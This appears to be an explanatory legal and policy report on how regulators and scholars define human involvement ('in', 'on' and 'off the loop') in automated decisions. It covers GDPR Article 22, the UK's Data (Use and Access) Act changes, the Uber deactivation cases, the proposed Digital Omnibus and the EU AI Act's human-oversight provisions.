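# Humans in the loop and off the loop: how regulators define human involvement in automated decisions, and what critics say

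## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "off the loop" mean?

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in a decision that a computer system also helps to make. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to sort job applicants, approve credit, support diagnoses and check benefit claims. A human "on the loop" usually means a person who supervises an automated process and can step in. Humans are "off the loop" when nobody takes part in, reviews or oversees the individual decisions. The phrases began as engineers' jargon, but lawmakers in Europe and North America now attach legal duties to these differences, so whether a duty applies can depend on what counts as taking part.

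In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain the difference between humans in the loop and off the loop with the example of a company that screens all its job applicants by software. Applicants submit a CV and a video in which they answer written questions. An algorithm scans the CV for particular terms and the video for traits such as "the willingness to work hard and persevere", then rejects everyone who falls short of certain criteria. If no person reviews the process, evaluates the decisions or oversees them in some other way, humans are off the loop. If the company uses the same software but a recruiter can change an individual rejection, approve it or put it into effect immediately, there is a human in the loop.

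The example is based on Crootof and colleagues' definition, under which a human in the loop is anyone who takes part in "a single, particular decision" that is "made in conjunction with an algorithm". By "algorithm" they mean anything from a fixed set of instructions to a system that learns from data. This can be called the "single-decision definition" because it depends on a person's part in one decision.

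The definition covers many kinds of involvement in that one decision. It includes the doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool on a patient, the pilot who shares control with an autopilot, the lawyer who resets a document-review program's search terms halfway through, and the commander who declines to attack a target that an algorithm recommended. The three professors add that it arguably also covers a system that lets an affected person demand human review before an automated decision takes effect. It excludes people who act outside that decision, such as the engineer who chose the training data for the hiring software and the manager who bought it, however much they shaped the result. For that reason, the professors themselves call their definition misleading.

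They also count as "in the loop" most of the people whom other writers place on the loop. A supervisor who watches rejections as they happen and can stop any one of them is usually described as on the loop, but their definition puts her in the loop because she can intervene in an individual case. A supervisor who sees only weekly error rates and can switch off the whole system fits their definition less easily, because she doesn't act on individual decisions.

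The person also doesn't have to be good at the job. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser set a higher bar, requiring "some degree of meaningful influence" before they count somebody as in the loop. Kaminski had taken a similar position in earlier work, and Crootof had argued that lawyers should treat a weapon with only nominal human involvement as effectively autonomous. In the joint article they deliberately drop this condition, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what the law expects, and a definition that left out ineffective reviewers would leave out the cases they want to examine.

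Regulators rarely write this definition down. Crootof and colleagues reconstruct it from what laws target, and they adopt it in order to criticise it. Their direct evidence is modest. In a footnote, they cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which focuses on the person involved while the algorithm is in use, not during its design or training. They also cite an Illinois statute on the automated analysis of video interviews and a Colorado statute that bars insurers from using discriminatory algorithms. The Colorado statute fits their claim only loosely, and they concede in the same footnote that some newer proposals address whole systems. Their reconstruction is best read as a description of a regulatory habit, which they then trace through many more laws.

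Statutes often avoid the loop terms. In EU law, as *When is a decision automated?* sets out, legal protection rests on two other concepts, the "solely automated" decision in the GDPR and the "high-risk" system in the AI Act. But a European Commission expert group did define the loop terms in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which the law firm Kramer Levin summarised in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group defined "human in the loop" as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", and added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. In the United States, Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes "human-in-the-loop provisions" as a significant new trend in state bills since 2025. Oregon's government goes further for its own staff. Its *Human in the loop documentation*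 (2026) requires a responsible person to check an AI system's output for accuracy and fitness for its purpose, and to be "willing to stand behind" it, so a clerk who approves everything unread would fail Oregon's test despite meeting the single-decision definition.

### How the words came to mean different things

In engineering, a loop is a circuit in which the result of each action becomes the next input. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. Aircraft designers meant this kind of circuit when they spoke of a "man in the loop", a phrase that became the title of a volume General Dynamics prepared for NASA (Smith, 1967, *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*). Smith recalled that the pilot of an early aircraft both guided it and kept it stable, and that the circuit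 became unstable without him. Autopilots later took over the stabilising, and the pilot became what Smith called a systems manager. Engineers modelled the pilot like any other component, with a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and a further lag for nerve and muscle.

Smith also identified a problem that writers on oversight still struggle with. A pilot with authority over an automatic system needs enough information to judge it and a way to interrupt it, and he can take over a loop only if he has been actively monitoring it. Smith reasoned that designers may as well make the pilot an essential part of the circuit, since he has to perform as though he were one.

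The engineer Thomas Sheridan called the manager's role supervisory control. In his definition, quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), human operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the control loop by itself. This is close to what people now call being on the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reserves "in the loop" for systems that take no action without a person's approval, which suits slow, separate decisions such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the machine acts independently. This suits situations where human decisions may come too late. When the human is out of the loop, the machine may get some initial guidance but otherwise runs alone.

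Military planners borrowed the terms and applied them to a different loop, the "OODA loop", which is the military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In 2009 the U.S. *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, which looked ahead to the unmanned aircraft of 2047, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. Planners expected technology to shorten the cycle to micro- or nanoseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each step.

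Opponents of such weapons adopted the same three categories. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a human is in the loop if a robot can select targets and use force only on a human command, on the loop if an operator can override the robot, and out of the loop if the robot acts without any human input. But the report counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that it hardly existed. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, illustrates the concern. The analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, wrote that the operator has half a second to override it and that few people are willing to challenge the machine's judgment. Under the single-decision definition, that operator is plainly in the loop. Both classifications are defensible because they serve different purposes. The campaigners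 wanted a ban to cover weapons with token supervision, while the law professors wanted to identify where the law had already put token supervisors.

In machine learning, the phrase covers people who may never see a decision about anyone. Workers who label data to train a system are humans in the loop, and so, as *Society-in-the-Loop* points out, is anyone who marks an email as spam and so helps improve the filter. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares an annotator who labels the examples that a learning system repeatedly selects as the ones it is least certain about with a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. A computer scientist may call both of them humans in the loop. Only the manager meets the single-decision definition, because the manager can change what happens to one applicant today, whereas the annotator affects how the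 system will treat future cases.

"On the loop" also varies in meaning. According to Kramer Levin, the Commission's 2019 guidelines extend it to people involved in designing a system, whereas in the debate on weapons it means an operator who can override a machine in action. Some scholars use "human in the loop" to mean an arrangement rather than a person. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, defines it as a process or design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into a decision-making system.

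Many writers would draw the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux would base the whole distinction on this difference, while Crootof and colleagues consider the person to be in the loop at both levels.

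*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and finds all three uses now combined in the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction. The user is supposed to prevent accidental harm, as a pilot would, and to authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator would. The developer may also train the next model on the record of the user's interactions with the agent.

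In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) doubt that the loop metaphor fits automated decisions at all. They distinguish the control loop of engineering from the information loop of everyday speech, as when someone keeps a colleague "in the loop" without expecting her to do anything, and from the learning loop, in which feedback improves a model. They argue that a deployed decision system normally lacks the return path that a control loop requires. Its information comes from many places, and the outcome does not routinely go back to them; a rejected applicant's CV does not change because of the rejection. This is right as engineering. They also claim that the phrase makes systems seem safe without justification, but this is harder to establish because they argue from how people use language and do not measure what readers take the phrase to mean.

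### What a machine can do alone, and whether anyone takes part

A system that can run without people may still have a human in the loop. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from level zero, where a person performs every task, to level five, where the vehicle can perform every task in all conditions. These levels describe what the vehicle can do, and a person may still drive a level-five car if it has a steering wheel. Crootof and colleagues point out that some level-five cars will have no human in the loop, while others will have one because the law gives a person in the car reasons to take control.

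A system can also be very simple and still leave humans off the loop. For example, a few lines of code might refuse every benefit claim filed after a deadline, without anyone looking at the refusals. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers systems that follow predefined rules and use no AI.

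### Automated decisions and the steps before them

Lawyers often divide an automated decision into stages. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes three stages, in which a system processes personal data, builds a profile and then makes the decision. Profiling means using personal data to analyse or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. In the hiring example, the software reads the CV and video, estimates how persevering the applicant is (the profile) and rejects her (the decision).

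A profile often takes the form of a score. Suppose the software marks each applicant out of 100 and rejects everyone below 60. The mark is the score, and 60 is the threshold, the cut-off that determines the outcome. Somebody chose that threshold, and raising it to 70 would reject more applicants without changing anyone's score. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines a confidence score, by contrast, as a measure of how certain or reliable a model's output is. An applicant's low mark may have a high confidence score or be little better than a guess, and a reviewer would want to know which.

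Many systems produce only a score or a recommendation and leave the outcome to a person, which engineers call decision support. Laws differ on whether this counts as an automated decision. A Colorado bill defines automated decision-making technology broadly to include scores, rankings and recommendations that "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). A narrower rule might cover only the final decision.

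With decision support, a person can have the final say but never really use it. In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, began using a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. Critics call it rubber-stamping when a person routinely approves a system's output and has no real influence on the result. European data protection authorities do not count this as human involvement. The Spanish regulator AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes EU guidelines under which a decision remains "based solely" on automated processing if someone routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The recruiter who approves every rejection is therefore in the loop by the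 single-decision definition, but the law may treat her decisions as fully automated.

One cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, even when there are signs that it is wrong. According to the EDPS, operators may also rubber-stamp a recommendation because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to question a complex system. Warning officials about bias will do little for those who are afraid of being blamed.

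All these people work inside what scholars call a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. For the hiring software, that includes the company that built it, the employer that uses it, the staff who set the criteria and anyone who audits the results. The EU's AI Act calls the organisation that develops a system or places it on the market the "provider", and the one that uses it the "deployer". The communication scholar Meg Leta Jones, in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), argued that people and machines depend on each other so closely that "humans will always be in the loop". If she is right, "off the loop" can describe how a single application was rejected, but not the system as a whole, because people are always involved in it.

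## When is a decision "solely automated" under European and British data protection law?

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a decision counts as "solely automated" when no person plays a meaningful part in it. European regulators set out that test in guidelines on Article 22, which doesn't itself use the word "meaningful". A Dutch appeal court applied a similar test to Uber, and the British Parliament has since written the test into statute. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people, and in most cases it lets those people request human review. It doesn't apply if a person has already played a meaningful part in the decision.

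### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule on solely automated decisions to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under that law, a court could not base an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile at all, whereas a public authority or a company could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis of the decision. The word "sole", which lawyers still argue about, was therefore in the law from the start, but only in the weaker of the two prohibitions.

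The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which each member state had to turn into national law. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the processing was intended to evaluate something about the person, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct.

The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 kept the core of the old rule, named profiling and added the person's explicit consent as a ground for such decisions. It also dropped the condition that the processing must evaluate the person. A speeding fine that follows automatically from a camera reading can therefore be an automated decision, even though nobody has built a profile of the driver.

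### What Article 22 covers and what it allows

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has a legal effect on a person or affects that person to a similar degree. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit.

It is harder to say which other effects are serious enough. The GDPR's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, give the examples of a lender's website automatically refusing a loan application and online recruitment without human involvement. The hiring software that rejects applicants without anyone looking is very close to the second example. Most online advertising falls outside the rule because seeing one advertisement instead of another rarely changes much for anyone.

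A decision that meets all three conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Organisations can use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity ("special category data" under the GDPR), in these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

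The contract exception matters most to employers and lenders, and it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". European regulators interpret that word narrowly in their guidelines. An organisation has to consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and if one would, the automated decision isn't necessary. The regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to produce a shortlist, because people could not practically sift them all, but an employer with forty applications would struggle to make that argument.

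Organisations that rely on a contract or on consent must also provide safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain its own suitable safeguards.

None of this helps people who don't know that software made the decision, so other articles of the GDPR require organisations to disclose automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. Three months later, according to Rijo, an Austrian court relied on the ruling to order a credit agency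 to supply a proper explanation within four weeks.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that a person must invoke. It opens with a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, which could mean that it applies only when somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that wrote the guidelines, read it as a prohibition. A rejected job applicant seldom knows how the employer made its decision, so a right that she had to invoke would rarely protect her, while a prohibition binds the employer even if she never objects. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

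### Involvement before the decision and intervention after it

Human involvement before a decision takes effect determines whether Article 22 applies. If it does, the affected person can ask for human intervention afterwards.

If a recruiter properly examines each rejection that hiring software proposes, the rejections are not solely automated, and the applicants have no right under Article 22 to a further review. If nobody examines them and the employer relies on the contract exception, a rejected applicant can ask for a person to reconsider. The offer of a later review doesn't make the original rejection a human decision. The GDPR is narrower on this point than the definition that Crootof and colleagues set out, under which a human is arguably in the loop wherever somebody can demand a review before the decision takes effect.

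The guidelines set similar standards for human involvement when a decision is made and when it is later reviewed. A person who reviews a decision at the applicant's request must have the authority and ability to change it, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant has supplied. The later reviewer may therefore learn something the first could not have known, such as that a gap in employment that lowered the applicant's score was parental leave.

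This arrangement gives employers an incentive to place a reviewer before the decision, because doing so lets them avoid both the restrictions and the duty to offer a review afterwards. If a reviewer who does almost nothing is enough, employers can avoid both with very little effort.

### How much involvement is enough?

Three Oxford scholars, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, warned in a 2017 article about the GDPR's supposed right to explanation that, if "solely" is read literally, a decision might not count as solely automated when a person takes part in it, even nominally. They presented this as a loophole and a weakness of the law.

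The drafting history of the GDPR suggests that lawmakers considered a broader rule and decided against it. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a rule against decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text contains only "solely".

That inference is weaker than it looks. "Predominantly" would have extended the article to decisions in which a person has some real influence but the machine has more. Lawmakers could reject that extension and still expect the article to cover decisions in which a clerk has no influence. The literal reading also makes the article almost pointless, since any organisation could avoid it by paying someone to press a button.

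The regulators closed the loophole as far as guidelines can. The Working Party adopted its guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them that May. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

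A recruiter could fail this test in several ways. She lacks authority if company policy forbids her to reinstate a rejected applicant. If nobody has taught her what the software measures, she can't judge when to distrust it. If her screen shows only a score of 54 and a red flag, she isn't considering the relevant data. She could also have the authority, training and information she needs but never use them. This is rubber-stamping, and the decision is still solely automated because she has no real influence on it.

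Influence is the hardest of these elements to prove. A careful recruiter who reads every file might still agree with good software 99 times out of 100, and a colleague who opens no files would leave nearly the same record of approvals. To tell them apart, a regulator has to look at other evidence, such as how long each review took, what the reviewer could see, and what happened when the reviewer disagreed with the software.

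Kaminski, one of the three professors behind the single-decision definition, supported the regulators' reading in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019). She argued that nobody can understand the GDPR from its articles alone, because companies and authorities also rely on the recitals and the guidelines. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show companies what regulators will enforce. In her view, the guidelines mean that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human merely rubber-stamps it.

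The regulators' reading has gained acceptance since 2017, but it is still an interpretation, and an organisation facing a large fine has a strong incentive to contest it. Two sets of proceedings against Uber have come closest to testing it.

### Two sets of proceedings against Uber

The first began with drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. They went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees in a specialist team investigated before anyone lost an account. A district court accepted this in March 2021.

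On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than purely symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions. The judgment is important for the argument about "solely" because people were undoubtedly involved, so Uber should have won on a literal reading. The court also put the burden on Uber to show that its staff had done something that mattered, which is sensible because a driver cannot know what happened inside the company's risk team.

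In the second case, the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The only larger fine in the history of European data protection law was the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The case started when 171 drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator passed it to the AP, which leads on Uber for the whole EU because of Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

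According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or customer reviews that were too low. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while deactivated. The AP concluded that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. It noted that Uber had since stopped both violations. The EDPB dates the events to between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, gives 2020 to 2022.

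*Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Uber's systems flagged some drivers for suspected fraud because they appeared to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and others because they appeared to accept trips they did not intend to complete. Both suspicions depend on what the driver intended. A detour might be a fraud, a closed road or a passenger's request, and a person could often find out which by asking the driver.

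Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber told reporters that the temporary suspensions were usually brief, which sounds like an argument that they did not affect drivers seriously enough to meet Article 22's third condition. For permanent deactivations, Uber disputes the facts, but reports of its position differ. Stanciuc reports that Uber says it has never automated one. According to Gore-Langton, Uber said it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would leave open whether it did so before.

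The appeal may therefore settle less about the meaning of "solely" than one might expect from the size of the fine. The AP found that the software acted without human involvement, so even the literal reading of Article 22 would cover it. The 2023 judgment remains the better guide to cases where a person took part and the question is whether their involvement mattered. The appeal could still clarify how long a suspension from work must last before it significantly affects someone.

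### The British version: Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since been amending its own version, the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines the decisions covered, 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, 22C sets out safeguards, and 22D lets ministers adjust the details.

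The new definition settles the argument over "solely" in favour of the regulators' reading. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The 2025 Act also added these words to the parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Those rules apply only to decisions with an adverse effect on someone, while Article 22A covers any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect.

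Parliament did not define "meaningful". The police rules require anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Presumably, the more a profile determines the outcome, the harder it is to show that a person decided it. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not involve a human meaningfully, and Article 22D gives them the same power outside policing. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve such regulations. A future government could use the power to rule out token reviews, or to approve a form of review that a court would have considered token.

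The definition became clearer, but the restriction became much weaker. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British employer no longer has to show that an automated rejection is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. It can rely on its own legitimate interests if these outweigh the applicant's. The older restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, where an organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

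In return, the organisation has to tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention when they ask for it. This moves most of the human work from before the decision to after it, and makes the person affected responsible for requesting it. Someone who is unaware of the decision, or too busy or discouraged to complain, will get no human involvement.

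An exception in the police rules lets a force withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation or national security. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect doesn't have to ask for this, and may never know that it happened.

Much now depends on how the ICO interprets "meaningful". It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, human involvement has to be active and not tokenistic, and reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This is close to the European guidelines, but with more emphasis on knowledge of the system.

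In the draft, the ICO also says that designing or developing the software is not meaningful human involvement, because it happens before any real decision and so can't directly influence a specific outcome. This follows the single-decision definition almost exactly. The rule makes sense as a way to prevent evasion, since every system has designers and a company could otherwise claim that none of its decisions are solely automated. But it is much more doubtful that designers have no direct influence on outcomes. An engineer who raises a hiring threshold from 60 to 70 rejects every applicant who scores in between, even if she never sees their applications.

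This is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft. Inside Privacy reports that the guidance doesn't cover systems that merely apply rules already set by a human, because they don't make a "decision" in the relevant sense. The ICO's example is a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type. A human's earlier choice of rule is apparently enough to mean that the law doesn't apply. The program from the previous section that refuses every late benefit claim looks quite similar to the card system, yet its effects on people can be severe, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would treat it as automated decision-making. A score with a cut-off is also a rule that somebody set. The ICO would probably answer that a score involves analysis of the person and a card type doesn't, but many systems will fall between the two.

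The draft is more generous to individuals when an organisation can't tell how serious a decision will be. Freezing a bank account might be a nuisance for one customer and leave another unable to pay the rent. Unless the bank is confident it can tell which customers a freeze would seriously affect, the ICO encourages it to apply the safeguards to everybody.

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's website still presented it as a draft in June. The final guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO has already applied its approach to recruitment, where it found that many employers described tools as "decision support" when the tools were in practice making the decisions.

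### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is also considering changes. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard identifies two proposed changes to Article 22.

One of the Commission's proposed changes would replace the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a list of the situations in which an organisation may take them. Contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent would remain the three permitted situations. A decision outside the list would still be unlawful, but the change could matter in practice because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously.

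The other change would have a more direct effect, because an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision instead. The word "necessary" would then restrict the exception much less than it does under the current guidelines. The employer with forty applications could no longer be denied the exception merely because a recruiter could have read them in an afternoon. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract, but choosing between candidates always meets that test.

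The Commission presents both changes as clarifications that would give organisations more legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, argues instead that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. It also fears that human intervention will become a formality. This is a prediction, since the proposal keeps the right to human intervention, but it is reasonable because an organisation that automates many more decisions will receive many more requests for review and will want to deal with them quickly.

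In their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, still described the current rule as a prohibition in principle.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted the proposed change to the structure of Article 22. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to leave that structure intact. A later compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restored the words "shall have the right not to be subject to". It also restated the safeguards in full, including human intervention and the right to contest a decision.

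The same text's recital on Article 22, however, kept the Commission's other idea, that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. It added only that, where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. It does not require a comparison with human review. If this approach becomes law, critics will have preserved the traditional wording of Article 22 but lost much of what the contract exception now requires.

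Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They had considered further drafts since May, so the wording on automated decisions may have changed again. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ambassadors had examined a compromise two weeks earlier without adopting it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final version, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's known objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, and the press paid little attention to Article 22 when covering the deal.

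The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, and the two institutions can't start negotiating until it does. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In June, a joint draft report from two of Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

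European data protection authorities plan a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. Because the negotiations are still to come, the authorities will probably start that work under the present Article 22, and employers will have to show what their recruiters do with the software's recommendations.

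## What do the EU AI Act and North American rules ask of the human?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as "high-risk", even if a person makes the final decision. An employer can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a recruiter properly examine each rejection, but the AI Act still covers the hiring software. In North America, California's rules work much like Article 22, while a new Colorado law applies when software has a real influence on an important decision. Canada's federal government requires more human involvement as the possible harm increases.

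### What Article 14 requires of the provider

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, so it covers the hiring software.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For example, if it can foresee that busy recruiters will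 treat a ranking as final, it should presumably design against that.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system before it reaches the market, where this is technically feasible, and can identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the hiring software could show a recruiter the applicant's CV before the score, and the instructions could tell the employer to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections. The provider may use either kind or both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

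The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables human oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and interpret the output correctly. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it safely.

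Article 14 therefore calls for the system to support people both in the loop and on the loop, but it doesn't generally require anyone to check each output. It would apparently allow an employer to let the software reject applicants by itself while a competent supervisor watched. The rejections would be solely automated decisions, so the employer would also have to satisfy Article 22.

### Can anyone meet these demands?

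Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), object that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in its overseers. They fear that oversight will exist in name only when people monitor systems they neither fully understand nor control. Article 14 is worded a little more modestly than this suggests, because it requires the provider to enable oversight only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. But somebody still has to do the monitoring, and a well-designed interface won't help an overseer who lacks the time or knowledge to use it.

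The AI Act's provision on automation bias requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but not to show that overseers rely on the output less as a result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to create awareness will be difficult to enforce. The neglect of context is serious because a recruiter with two minutes for each application may know all about automation bias and still have no time to do anything but approve what the software recommends.

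There is also no agreed way to tell whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in judging whether overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but would need some kind of trial with known errors to find out whether an overseer would press it at the right moment. Article 14 doesn't prescribe such a trial.

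### When two people have to check

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act therefore requires human involvement in each individual case and doesn't leave the deployer to decide how much is proportionate.

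The word "separately" is important because a second officer who only countersigns the first officer's conclusion adds little protection. But the two-person rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A mistaken identification in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so legislators can remove the second check in some of the cases where people have most to lose.

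### Whom the deployer must put in charge

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An employer therefore can't satisfy the Act by giving the job to a junior assistant who isn't allowed to reinstate an applicant. Article 26 doesn't define "support", though enough time to read the files would be an obvious part of it. The employer is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

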